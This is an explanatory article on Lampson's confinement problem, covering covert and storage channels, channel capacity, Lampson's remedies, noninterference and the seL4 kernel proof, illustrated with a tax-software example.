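# Lampson's Confinement Problem: Covert Channels and the Limits of Sealed Boundaries

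## Programs, shared machines and the measurement of information

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to let a program work on private data while ensuring that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller. Lampson named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). It is hard because a running program affects the machine it runs on, and other programs on that machine can detect the effects.

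*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) gives the example of Bob, who keeps his finances in a spreadsheet that he trusts. He wants to send the figures to WebTax, a program distributed by a firm called Preparer, and get back a finished tax form. WebTax has to read Bob's income to do this, but Bob does not trust it to keep that income from Preparer. He could check the program's code, but that is difficult, and most taxpayers could not do it.

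Preparer also has a secret to protect, a database that might hold its methods for minimising tax. The finished form necessarily reveals a little about those methods, and Bob might work some of them out by submitting many returns and comparing the results. Myers and Liskov think Preparer can accept this leak if it charges more per form than the information in each form is worth. But if WebTax ran on a computer that Bob fully controlled, he could take the whole database, which Preparer could not accept. Both parties therefore depend on a machine that neither of them controls.

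The question is whether anyone can seal the boundary around a program like WebTax so that only the tax form gets out. If nobody can, a second question is what a boundary is when something always leaks through it. That question also matters for theories that use information flow to define the edge of an agent.

### What the operating system shares and what it checks

The operating system, which Lampson called by an older name, the supervisor, runs other programs and manages the hardware for them. Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2020), in *Introduction to Operating Systems*, explain its main technique with two small demonstrations. In the first, four copies of a program run on a computer with a single processor, each printing its own letter once a second. The letters come out interleaved, as if four processors were at work, because the operating system is switching the one processor among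 the programs. In the second, two copies of a program each store a number at the same memory address and count upwards without disturbing each other. Each appears to have the memory to itself, but the operating system has mapped the identical addresses to different places in physical memory. The operating system does not give each program a private disk, however, because people usually want one program to read the files that another has written.

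Sharing a computer saves money because programs spend much of their time waiting for a disk or a person at a keyboard, and while one waits another can use the processor. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), describe how one machine can imitate several, each with no sign of the others "except that each runs more slowly than usual". That exception matters for confinement, because if a program slows down when its neighbour is busy, its speed carries some information about the neighbour. Saltzer and Schroeder's design rule is to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, because every one of them is a potential path for information between users.

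Operating systems protect data mainly through access control. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each item, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. In a common version, the guard holds an access control list, which names the users who may use the item and what each may do with it. When a program asks to write to a file, the system finds the user's name on the file's list and allows the request only if that entry permits writing. A simpler guard protects memory. The hardware checks that every address a program uses falls within the range the operating system has assigned to that program, and only the operating system can change the range.

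All of these checks apply at the moment of access, and WebTax passes them because Bob wants it to read his records. Myers and Liskov say that access control does not govern what WebTax does with the records afterwards, since it can block the release of data but cannot restrict data already released. Saltzer and Schroeder had called the missing ability "putting strings on information", and they also used a tax example, in which a person who gives income figures to a tax advisor wants some way to stop the advisor from passing them to a firm that prepares mailing lists. In 1975 few computer systems offered this kind of control, and those that did offered it incompletely.

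One could try isolating the program, but Myers and Liskov object that this tends to make programs useless, because the restrictions apply to all data, secret or not. They propose attaching labels to data that state who owns each item and who may read it. The compiler for their programming language, Jif, then rejects programs that would send data somewhere its label does not allow. Myers and Liskov concede that this misses certain covert channels, which are paths that carry information without being intended to, because some of them are hard to identify at the level of a programming language. For example, a program's code does not state how running it will affect the speed of other programs on the same machine.

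### High, Low and help from the inside

Security researchers call the party that holds secrets High and the party that must not learn them Low. The names fit military computers that handle documents at several classification levels, where information may move from Low to High but not from High to Low. In the tax case, WebTax is on High's side once it has read Bob's income, and any program Preparer runs on the same computer is Low. For the secrets in Preparer's database, the roles are reversed and Bob is Low.

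*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) explains what it means for nothing to leak by comparing two runs of a machine that start out identical except for the value of High's secret. If Low cannot tell the runs apart, no information has flowed from High to Low. Formal definitions such as noninterference make this idea exact. In Bob's case, he might have earned 40,000 in one run and 90,000 in the other. Preparer's program would have to observe the same things in both runs, and at the same times if it has a clock.

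How badly a machine fails this test depends on what is running inside High. The worst case is a program that is trying to leak the secret. Buckley and colleagues call such a program a Trojan and the receiving program outside a spy. The same people may have written both, so the two can use a code agreed in advance. They can communicate this way without either one accessing a file it has no right to. For example, WebTax might compute heavily for a tenth of a second to signal a 1 and stay idle for as long to signal a 0, while Preparer's program measures its own speed and records the digits.

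A side channel, by contrast, leaks information from a program that is not trying to send any. Suppose WebTax is honest but takes longer to process returns with many deductions. An observer on the same machine could learn something about Bob's deductions from the delay. Without a partner inside the program, the observer can learn only what its ordinary work reveals. The same physical effect can serve as a covert channel or a side channel, depending on whether the program cooperates with the observer.

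Buckley and colleagues give two reasons to design against a cooperating sender, even though most programs are not spies. Any sufficiently complex program probably contains bugs that an attacker could use to turn it into a Trojan, unless someone has proved it correct. The Spectre attacks even assembled a Trojan from fragments of harmless code that the processor had executed speculatively. An operating system therefore cannot assume that the programs it runs are trustworthy, and a web browser or phone app with access to private data raises the same concern as WebTax. Assuming the worst also has a practical advantage, because a limit that holds against a sender doing everything possible to leak information also holds against one that leaks by accident through the same channel.

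### Bits, entropy and capacity

Stating such a limit requires a unit of information. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) supplied the theory for telephone and telegraph engineers, and very little had to be added to apply it to covert channels. The paper sets aside the meaning of a message and treats it as one of several that the sender might have chosen. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so a switch with two positions stores one bit and ten such switches store ten.

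When the possibilities are not equally likely, the unlikely ones are more informative. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, call −log₂ P(x) the "surprise" of an outcome x that has probability P(x). A certain outcome has a surprise of zero, and an outcome with probability 1/8 has a surprise of three bits. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

If Preparer already knows that Bob falls into one of four income bands, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (1/8 × 3), or 1.75 bits. If the four bands were equally likely, it would be 2 bits. Shannon used these same probabilities to show that entropy has a practical meaning. If the four cases are encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average length over many messages is exactly 1.75 binary digits.

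Now let X be what High puts into a channel and Y what Low gets out of it. Low sees Y and may still be unsure about X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is the uncertainty that has gone:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If Y always reveals X exactly, H(X|Y) is zero and the mutual information equals H(X). If Y is statistically independent of X, H(X|Y) equals H(X) and the mutual information is zero. A sealed boundary would have to keep the mutual information at zero whatever High does.

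The phrase "whatever High does" is needed because mutual information depends on the sender as well as on the channel. A Trojan that always sends 0 conveys nothing, however good the channel. As Moskowitz and Kang put it, the sender can do nothing about the noise but can choose how often to use each symbol. Channel capacity is the mutual information under the best choice:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all probability distributions of the input X

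A channel in MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) illustrates the definitions. It carries one binary digit at a time and flips it with probability 0.1. WebTax could create a similar channel by setting some shared feature of the machine to 0 or 1, with other users' activity flipping one reading in ten.

Although nine digits in ten arrive intact, the channel carries less than 0.9 bits per use, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. Shannon explained this with a milder case, a channel that sends 1,000 digits a second and corrupts 1 in 100. Its rate is 919 bits per second, not 990. If the noise were so heavy that every digit was as likely to arrive flipped as not, half would still be right by chance, but the channel would carry no information, since the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

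For the channel with one error in ten, suppose first that the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, so that H(X) is 1 bit. After each reading the receiver is 90% sure of what went in. The remaining uncertainty is

H(X|Y) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469

which leaves a mutual information of about 0.53 bits per use. Other habits of sending do worse:

| Share of 1s sent | H(X) | H(X\|Y) | I(X;Y) |
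|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.258 | 0.211 |
| 30% | 0.881 | 0.425 | 0.456 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

No other mixture gives a higher value than the last row. Shannon showed that mutual information also equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), the entropy of the output minus the part due to noise. Here the noise contributes 0.469 bits whatever the sender does, and a binary output has at most 1 bit of entropy, which it reaches when 0 and 1 are equally common. The capacity is therefore 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits per use.

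The table also roughly illustrates the difference between a covert channel and a side channel. An honest program that produced a 1 in a tenth of its uses of the channel would leak 0.211 bits per use. A Trojan on the same channel could reach the capacity of 0.531 bits per use. Since nobody can be sure which is running, the capacity is the safer figure to quote.

Noise does not prevent a sender from communicating accurately, and for confinement this is the most troubling part of Shannon's theory. The crudest remedy for noise is repetition. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes a majority vote, MacKay calculates that the error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, but the channel becomes three times slower. About sixty repetitions reduce the error rate to one in 10¹⁵. Shannon proved in 1948 that at any rate below capacity some code makes errors as rare as the sender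 likes, while no code can do so above capacity. Until then, people widely believed that near-perfect accuracy required a rate close to zero. With a capacity of 0.53, a sender needs only about two uses of the channel per digit, instead of sixty, provided the message is long enough to encode in large blocks. A million-bit file of tax records would take a little under two million uses.

Noise therefore slows a determined sender but does not stop it. How much it slows the sender depends on how long each use of the channel takes, so Moskowitz and Kang distinguish capacity per use from capacity per unit of time. If every symbol takes the same time to send, dividing the capacity per use by that time gives the capacity per unit of time. This conversion fails when the symbols are themselves delays, because changing the mix of symbols also changes how long the message takes.

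## Lampson's 1973 statement of the confinement problem

In his three-page note, Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a program to leak data, then looked for rules that would block them all. He did not calculate any capacities. He argued that confinement was possible, though he doubted that anyone could be sure of having found every leak. People sometimes mistakenly summarise the note as a proof that confinement is impossible.

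### Customer, service and owner

In Lampson's terms, the customer is the program that holds the private data, and the service is the program that works on the data for the customer. The service's owner must not learn the data. In the tax example, Bob is the customer, WebTax is the service and Preparer is the owner.

Lampson thought designers already knew well enough how to stop a service from reading or changing anything the customer had not given it. But the service could still harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner.

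He saw no general technical remedy for bad work, short of certifying the program, but bad work does leave evidence. If WebTax gets Bob's tax wrong, Bob can use the faulty form to claim compensation. If WebTax gets the tax right but also passes his income to Preparer, the form looks correct, and Bob will generally have no sign of the leak. Jonathan Millen, who worked on covert channels at the MITRE Corporation, made a similar point in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser. Theft through a covert channel leaves the original data in place, so it can go unnoticed, and a victim who does notice is often reluctant to admit it. Millen's only evidence of real attacks before 1999 was that Robert Morris, a senior government security scientist, had once told a workshop that some had occurred. Since Bob can't count on discovering a leak afterwards, he needs protection while the program runs.

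Lampson wanted to be able to confine any program, including one written to leak. He did not promise that every program would still work under confinement, and a program that tried to escape might get stuck. Confinement in his sense is a constraint the system places on a program while it runs, and the same program can run without it at other times. For example, WebTax could be confined while working on Bob's return and later run unconfined for Preparer.

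### Seven ways to leak

Lampson numbered his examples from zero and spelled out remedies for some of them. For files and messages, he said only that the supervisor could use fairly straightforward techniques, so those rows list the obvious remedies.

| Leak | What carries the data | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Memory | The service's own variables, which last until its owner calls it | Letting nothing survive inside the service between calls |
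| 1. Permanent file | A file in the owner's directory | Barring the service from writing where an unconfined program can read |
| 2. Temporary file | A working file that the owner reads before it disappears | Barring the service from giving outsiders access to the file |
| 3. Message | The system's facility for messages between programs | Refusing to deliver messages to unconfined programs |
| 4. Bill | The amount charged | Letting the customer work out the amount |
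| 5. File interlock | Whether a file is in use | Hiding from outsiders that the service is reading the file |
| 6. System load | The speed of other programs on the machine | Making the load follow a pattern that the customer has set |

Files and messages exist to hold or move data, so a supervisor knows where to look for leaks. In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Steven Lipner of MITRE proposed a way to prove that an operating system stops a "borrowed" program from writing to storage in violation of a stated policy. Many programs need temporary files, and Lampson thought it unreasonable to forbid them, though a complete ban on writing would be simpler. These files become harmful when the service gives its owner access to them, because the owner can then check at intervals whether a file exists and copy its contents before the service finishes.

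WebTax can use a file interlock to signal without writing anything. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so WebTax can send a 1 or a 0 by opening or closing a file that Preparer's program then tries to write to. Lampson's remedy is to copy the file when an outsider tries to write to it. WebTax keeps reading the copy, and the outsider gets no indication that anyone was using the file.

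WebTax affects the system load just by running, so it could signal by switching between heavy computing and idleness or by varying its mix of computing and disk use. Lampson noted that information theory applies to this noisy channel, so data can get through however small the effect, as long as it is not zero.

### The bill

The bill is harder to deal with than a file because the supervisor can't block it. Preparer has to receive a copy to get paid. If WebTax could write anything on the bill, it could include Bob's whole tax return.

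Restricting the form of the bill greatly reduces how much it can leak. If the bill may contain only an amount of money, and WebTax can choose freely among N amounts, each bill carries at most log₂ N bits. That is 6 bits for whole-dollar amounts from $1 to $64, and about 20 bits for amounts in cents up to $10,000. These figures fit Lampson's estimate that a suitably restricted bill would leak a few bits or tens of bits. Bob might not notice the leak, because a price of $61.07 looks ordinary even if Preparer and WebTax have agreed that a final 7 means an income above 70,000.

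The limit reaches zero only when N is 1. A flat fee would achieve this, but then Preparer could not charge more for a complicated return than for a simple one. Closing the path while keeping variable prices requires someone other than WebTax to choose the amount.

Lampson proposed that the customer determine the bill. He admitted that this seems absurd at first, but pointed out that industrial purchasing already works this way. The vendor publishes its prices, the buyer works out the total and sends an order, and the vendor can reject it. If Preparer charges $40 plus $2 for each deduction, and Bob has twelve deductions, he enters $64. WebTax does not set the figure, so it cannot hide information in it. If Bob does not want to calculate the total himself, a trusted intermediary could do it automatically from a precise statement of the prices.

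Preparer can still work out from $64 that Bob claimed twelve deductions, but this follows from the published prices, so Bob can see it before he buys. The right to turn down an order can also leak information, a problem Lampson did not discuss. If WebTax could refuse the job after reading Bob's figures, and Preparer heard about the refusal, the decision to accept or refuse would give Preparer one bit of information. WebTax therefore has to base that decision on the order alone.

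A second bill may cover the use of the computer. If Preparer pays for the processor time WebTax uses, WebTax can encode data in how long it runs, and Preparer can read the data off the invoice. Lampson's solution is for the customer to pay for these resources.

Lampson's remedy closes this channel only if the customer, or someone the customer trusts, can compute the exact price. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, considers a case where the pricing routine is part of a complicated proprietary program that the owner cannot practically rewrite or share, and the customer can judge only whether a bill is roughly plausible. The customer then cannot close the channel and can only put an upper limit on the leak, which is the channel's estimated capacity multiplied by the number of messages. If Bob would accept any price from $60 to $70, to the cent, each bill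 could carry about 10 bits, and twelve bills could carry about 120.

### From total isolation to masking

Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it keeps no information within itself from one call to the next. Otherwise WebTax could leak nothing while working for Bob, then hand over his data when Preparer called it later. The rule prevents only this leak through memory, not the others on the list. Lampson thought it was easy to enforce on most systems of the time. In the programming language ALGOL, for example, a procedure is memoryless if it has no variables that persist between calls and refers to none outside itself.

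He then states a rule that would guarantee confinement, which he calls total isolation. A confined program must make no calls on any other program. The rule is impractical because he counts any transfer of control that the confined program causes as a call. Opening a file is a call on the supervisor, and the file interlock shows that even such an innocent request can leak. A program on an ordinary shared computer also can't avoid calling the supervisor involuntarily, such as when it needs data that the machine has moved from memory to disk, or when its turn on the processor runs out.

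The next rule, transitivity, allows some calls. If a confined program calls a program that is not trusted, that program must be confined too. WebTax could use a separate program to look up tax rates, as long as that program was also unable to pass anything on. If every program in the chain were confined, nothing could leak. But the chain soon reaches the supervisor, which Lampson says cannot be confined because it has to deal with Preparer's programs as well as Bob's.

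For Lampson, a customer trusts the supervisor if he believes that it will not leak his data or help a confined program to do so. A supervisor that does not leak data itself might still easily help a confined program leak it. Designers added file interlocks to stop programs from spoiling each other's files, but the interlocks also gave WebTax a way to signal. Bob could also be wrong to trust the supervisor, which deserves his trust only if it guards against every possible leak.

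Bob no longer has to trust WebTax, but he now depends on the supervisor. Lampson later described this kind of dependence as general. His slides for a 2015 talk, *Perspectives on Security*, list methods of isolation with the "host" that each relies on. A process relies on the operating system, a virtual machine on the software that runs it, and an air gap (the absence of any network connection) on physics. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Millen said that he distrusted even the hardware and firmware underneath the operating system.

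Lampson's last two rules cover how a trustworthy supervisor should treat the channels that remain after it has secured storage. The first, masking, generalizes his solution for the bill. The customer must determine everything that a confined program puts into channels such as the bill and the system load. For the load, Bob might specify that WebTax will appear to use ten seconds of processor time and make 500 disk requests, whatever is in his return. He must choose these figures without regard to his income, because otherwise they could reveal information about it.

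The bill needs no further protection, because WebTax never writes it. But WebTax inevitably affects the load, and Bob cannot rely on it to match his figures. Lampson therefore adds enforcement, which requires the supervisor to make the program's effect on the machine match what the customer specified. If WebTax finishes after six seconds, the supervisor could keep the machine looking busy for four more and add spurious disk requests. Preparer's program would then observe the same load in the two runs with different incomes.

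Lampson called enforcement "conceptually straightforward" but warned that it could be expensive. Bob has to allow enough time for the longest job he expects, and the machine wastes the leftover time on every shorter job. Designers have since developed other methods of enforcement, which have their own drawbacks.

### What Lampson meant by covert

Lampson sorted his examples into three categories. Storage channels use anything the supervisor maintains that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later. Legitimate channels are ones the service is supposed to use, such as the bill. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on the system load.

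Lampson counted the file interlock as storage because the supervisor has to record whether a file is open, and one program can change that record while another tests it. This left the system load as the only covert channel among his seven examples.

The term "covert channel" soon changed meaning. By 1975, Lipner was linking covert channels with the perception of time. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), observes that Lampson's term excluded storage and legitimate channels, whereas researchers now call both storage and timing channels covert. They treat Lampson's legitimate channels as information hiding, in which two parties who are allowed to communicate hide forbidden content in permitted messages. Under current usage, the file interlock is a covert channel, while putting a code in the bill is information hiding.

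The definition of a covert channel also changed. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) collects several definitions. Lampson's depends on what the designers intended a channel for. The US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, first published in 1983 and often called the Orange Book, define a covert channel as one that lets a process transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Under this definition, the same path can be covert on one machine and permitted on another. Any path between two programs is covert if the policy forbids them to communicate at all, but if the policy allows messages from one to the other, a path in that direction may be authorised.

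Some recent authors apply later terms to the 1973 note. *Causality Laundering* (2026), a paper on leaks from AI agents that use software tools, credits Lampson with dividing covert channels into storage and timing channels. Lampson did not use the term "timing channel", and he did not count storage channels as covert. His statement that masking is enough to block all legitimate and covert channels therefore does not cover storage channels, which he leaves to other techniques.

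### How far Lampson thought confinement was possible

Lampson says that writing a trustworthy supervisor is hard, but that the rest of his note will argue it is possible. He says the number of channels is surprisingly large but certainly not infinite, so the task is to list and block them all. He then adds that there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity.

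The two statements are compatible, because he has methods for blocking the channels he knows about but no way to show that he knows about all of them. He therefore assumes, for what he calls a "plausibility argument", that his examples cover the full range. He had reason to be cautious. The two examples that cause the most trouble for his rules, the file interlock and the system load, came from A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, so there might well have been other channels that he had missed.

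If the list were complete, a supervisor that followed the rules would confine its programs. A supervisor might even confine them without anyone being able to show that it had. To prove confinement impossible, Lampson would have had to show that every shared machine has some channel no supervisor can block, and he offered no such argument. He expressed his doubt as a matter of likelihood and did not extend it to very simple systems.

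Schroeder de Witt is more careful than the usual summary, writing that Lampson "suspects" that guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible in even moderately complicated systems. This is fair if a guarantee requires a rigorous and complete list of channels, but it leaves out Lampson's argument that a trustworthy supervisor is possible. The stronger reading, that confinement is impossible, was appealing. Millen joked in 1999 that nobody wanted to fund a system with no covert channels, because that would mean giving up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done".

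Lampson himself sounded less hopeful in 2015. His slides include the line "Abstractions don't keep secrets", next to a list of covert channels through timing, radiation and power. Files and processes are abstractions in this sense, and they leave out physical effects of the machine underneath. He also complained of a "misguided search for perfection" in computer security and advised people to lower their aspirations, since at best they could make only simple things secure. This judgement about what designers can achieve in practice is close to the doubt he had expressed about systems of moderate complexity.

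The 1973 note already allows a system to limit the capacity of covert channels instead of closing them, if closing them would take too many resources and the customer can accept some leakage. Lampson recommended this because it took fewer resources, and did not say that closing the channels was impossible. Bob might accept a channel that would take a century to transmit his tax return. But he can estimate the capacity only of channels that somebody has identified, so setting a limit makes those easier to deal with but doesn't help find others.

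## Storage channels: signalling through shared state

Lampson thought the main difficulty with storage channels was identifying every kind of storage a supervisor maintains, but he did not pursue the problem. *Covert Channel Analysis* (Loepere, 1984), a bulletin for the developers of the Multics operating system, counts as storage anything in the system that one running program can set and another can sense, whatever their authorisations. This definition covers much more than files and memory, including whether a disk is full.

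### Three files and one bit

Lampson's note includes a complete protocol for leaking data through file interlocks. WebTax needs only permission to read three files that Preparer can write. Each file represents a binary digit, which is 1 if the file is open and 0 if it is closed. One program sets the digit by opening or closing the file, and the other tests it by trying to open the file. The digit is 1 if the system refuses and 0 if the attempt succeeds, in which case the testing program closes the file.

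One file is not enough, because neither program knows when the other will get its turn on the processor. If Preparer's program finds the file open twice in a row, WebTax may have sent two 1s, or it may not have run since the first test. Lampson therefore uses one file for the data and two as clocks. WebTax opens the send clock to announce that a digit is ready, and Preparer's program opens the receive clock to confirm that it has read the digit. Sending a 1 goes as follows:

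| Step | Action | Data | Send clock | Receive clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | closed | closed | closed |
| 1 | WebTax opens the data file, then the send clock | open | open | closed |
| 2 | Preparer's program finds the send clock open, tests the data file, records a 1 and opens the receive clock | open | open | open |
| 3 | WebTax finds the receive clock open and closes the send clock | open | closed | open |
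| 4 | Preparer's program finds the send clock closed and closes the receive clock | open | closed | closed |
| 5 | WebTax finds the receive clock closed and prepares the next digit | open | closed | closed |

To send a 0, WebTax makes sure the data file is closed before it opens the send clock. Either program can stall for an hour at any step without losing a digit, and neither has to measure time. A test briefly opens the file, so a program trying to open it may find it busy, but it can try again.

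Lampson's remedy of giving WebTax a private copy breaks the protocol at step 2. The send clock then always looks closed to Preparer's program, so it waits forever for the first digit. The receive clock still works, but it carries information only from Preparer to WebTax, which confinement allows.

The copy takes up disk space, however, and free disk space is also something that one program can change and another can test.

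### A proof and a leak in the same kernel

Millen learned about covert channels from a case of this kind. He was at a MITRE meeting about an experimental security kernel (the protected core of an operating system) for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer. He had just finished proving that the kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of access rules for computers that hold classified data. The rules forbid a process to read an object classified above its own level or to write to one classified below it. The second rule is known as the *-property (pronounced "star property").

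The kernel's designer, Lee Schiller, then explained that a High process could signal to a Low one by using up the disk quota. Millen remembers finding this "profoundly disturbing".

Loepere describes how such a signal works. Suppose one block of disk space is left. High takes the block to send a 1 and leaves it free to send a 0. Low then requests a block for its own file and records a 1 if the system refuses.

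The leak is consistent with Millen's proof, which covered reading and writing the objects in the model. High wrote only to a High file, and Low only tried to extend a Low file, so both obeyed the rules. The information passed through the system's record of free space, which the rules did not treat as an object with a classification.

Classifying the disk-space record would not have solved the problem. If it were High, the system could not report a full disk to Low. If it were Low, High could not store anything, because storing data changes the record. Loepere's solution gives each process a fixed limit. The limits add up to no more than the whole disk, so one process can never use up another's share. The drawback is that no process can use the space another leaves empty.

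### Saltzer's reply to Lipner

A rule meant to stop leaks can also create one. In his 1975 comment on Lampson's note, Lipner wrote that either the *-property or another rule, the high water mark, could solve the confinement problem for storage channels. Under the high water mark rule, every object a program creates gets the highest classification of anything the program has read. Once WebTax has read Bob's secret records, every file it creates is also secret, so Preparer's program cannot open them.

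Saltzer (1975), in *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, pointed out that Preparer's program may not need to open the secret files. If it can detect that objects exist regardless of their classification, it can count the new ones. A confined program can then send a ten-bit message by creating between 0 and 1,023 objects. WebTax could report an income of 90,000 by creating 90 empty files, one for each thousand, all correctly marked secret.

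Saltzer thought the *-property avoided this problem because it appeared to prohibit detectable object creation. Presumably, adding a name to a list that Low can read counts as writing to a Low object. He concluded that the *-property solves the confinement problem for storage channels whenever it is in force, and suggested renaming it the "confinement property". This conclusion was too strong, because the *-property is part of the model that Millen's kernel obeyed, and the disk quota still leaked information. The rule can block a channel only if somebody has recognised the shared state as an object and applied the rule to it.

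### Searching with a matrix

In 1983 the computer scientist Richard Kemmerer published a systematic way to look for such state, the shared resource matrix. The analyst gives each shared attribute of the system a row and each operation a column, then marks whether the operation reads the attribute (R), modifies it (M) or does both. An operation counts as reading an attribute if its result depends on it, even if the only result is an error message. For a very simple file system the matrix might look like this:

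| Attribute | Open file | Close file | Read from file | Add to file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a file | | | R | M |
| Whether a file is open | R, M | M | | |
| Free disk space | | | | R, M |

An attribute can carry a signal only if its row contains both an M and an R. All three rows do, so the analyst next checks whether High can perform the modifying operation and Low the reading one. The access rules prevent this for file contents but not for the other two rows, which are the file-interlock channel and the disk-quota channel. Kemmerer also required that the two programs have some way to synchronize, such as Lampson's clocks.

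Some reads are indirect. If the system recorded the amount of free space in a public log whenever a file grew, anyone reading the log would learn about free space, although "Read from file" has no R in that row. The analyst has to keep adding these indirect entries until no new ones appear.

The method can miss any attribute nobody thought to list. Loepere describes a channel that would survive even if every process had its own disk quota. Suppose the system hands out disk blocks in numerical order and reveals their numbers. Low asks for a block, waits, and asks for another. If it gets blocks 500 and 501, High took nothing in between, but if it gets 500 and 502, High took one. The number of the next free block carries the signal, and the matrix above has no row for it.

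According to Millen, people preferred this method to the automated tools of the time because those tools needed formal specifications, which programmers disliked writing. One could fill in a matrix from just a summary of the system's commands, though he did not recommend it. Such a summary might well omit the order in which the system allocates blocks.

The Multics team relied on experts to think of possible channels. Loepere describes shutting several people in a room who knew the system well enough to propose ways to exploit its mechanisms, while the others explained "how stupid the ideas are". The team then researched the ideas to see which channels really existed. Neither approach can show that its list of channels is complete, which was Lampson's original worry.

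### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, defines the absence of leaks without mentioning particular attributes. Let w be a sequence of inputs from all the users of a system, in order. Let X be High and Y be Low, and let Y(w) be what Low observes after w. High does not interfere with Low if, for every possible w,

Y(w) = Y(w with X's inputs deleted)

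If the disk has one free block and w consists of High taking it and Low then asking for one, Low is refused. With High's input deleted, Low gets the block, so the two sides of the equation differ and the system fails the test. If each process has its own quota, Low gets the block either way. Saltzer's example fails because Low counts 90 files on one side and none on the other. The equation detects both leaks without anyone having to classify the shared state. When the equation holds, any channel from High to Low has zero capacity.

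Checking every possible sequence directly is impractical, so researchers use unwinding theorems, which reduce the problem to single steps. They choose a "view", the part of the machine's state that can affect what Low observes. They then prove that High's steps never change the view, and that any other step taken from two states with the same view leads to two states that also share a view. Millen says choosing the view is the hard part. If it includes details that Low can never observe, the proof can fail even when there is no leak.

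The equation applies to a mathematical model of a system, so its usefulness depends on how much of the real system the model includes. If Y(w) covers the answer to a request but not how long it took, a system can satisfy the equation and still leak information through delays. The equation is also too strict for many systems, because it forbids even a bill that depends on Bob's tax return. Practical versions therefore start from a policy that lists the permitted information flows.

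### The seL4 proof

In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues reported in *seL4* a machine-checked proof of this kind for a working kernel. seL4 is a microkernel, which provides only a few basic mechanisms and leaves services such as file systems to ordinary programs. The proof applies to the 8,830 lines of C code that implement it. Earlier proofs for comparable kernels covered models that had been checked against the code by hand.

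The proof concerns a machine divided into partitions, each containing some programs and their memory. A policy states which partitions may send information to which others. Murray and colleagues assume that every program running after setup is malicious, that the programs cooperate, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code.

The theorem concerns what a partition p can learn. If two states of the machine, s and t, agree on the scheduler's own data and on everything that the policy allows to influence p during the next n steps, then p's contents will be identical after n steps from either state. For example, if WebTax and Preparer's program are in separate partitions and the policy permits no flow from WebTax to Preparer, Preparer's partition will have the same contents whether Bob earned 40,000 or 90,000.

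This property, called nonleakage, differs slightly from the equation above because it does not delete High's steps. seL4 runs the partitions in a fixed rotation with fixed time slots, and every partition is allowed to see this schedule. Low can therefore determine that High has run, but not what High did.

Murray and colleagues did most of the reasoning on a simpler specification of the kernel. An earlier proof had shown that the C code does only what the specification allows, but secrecy proved for a specification does not automatically hold for the code. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a specification that lets a function return any integer. Code that returns High's secret number would satisfy it. The seL4 team therefore had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome a user program could see. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months and exposed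 several cases in which the kernel based visible choices on data missing from the specification.

The modelled state includes all physical memory that user programs can reach, the processor's registers, the interrupt settings and the kernel's own data. The kernel keeps one page of memory that every program uses in turn, so the team had to prove that nothing from one partition remains there when the next one starts.

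The proof also revealed channels that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that let a program use an object. It destroys an object when the last capability for it is deleted. When one partition deletes its capability, the object is destroyed only if no other partition still holds one, so the deletion can reveal whether another partition does. The team closed this channel by requiring an extra copy of every capability that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no partition can delete it. They also found that the kernel did not isolate one partition's interrupts from another's, so they required the system to disable all interrupts except the timer.

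seL4 has no common pool of kernel memory that programs could exhaust to create another version of the disk-quota channel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that a program that needs the kernel to store something must supply the memory from its own share. Heiser presents this as protection against programs that try to starve others of memory, but it also follows Loepere's remedy of dividing a resource in advance.

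### What the model leaves out

Buckley and colleagues call storage channels a solved problem because of this proof. That is fair for the state in the model, where the proof provides the rigorous search that Lampson doubted anyone could make. But the 2013 proof assumed that the hardware, compiler, start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly were correct. It also assumed that devices could not access memory directly and that partitions could not communicate through external devices. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but Heiser notes that the verification still covers only single-core configurations.

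Murray and colleagues described how a storage channel could exist despite their proof about seL4. Someone might adapt the kernel to a processor with extra registers that it never reads, and forget to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could then leave data in a register for the next to read. The proof would still be valid for its model of the processor, which doesn't include that register.

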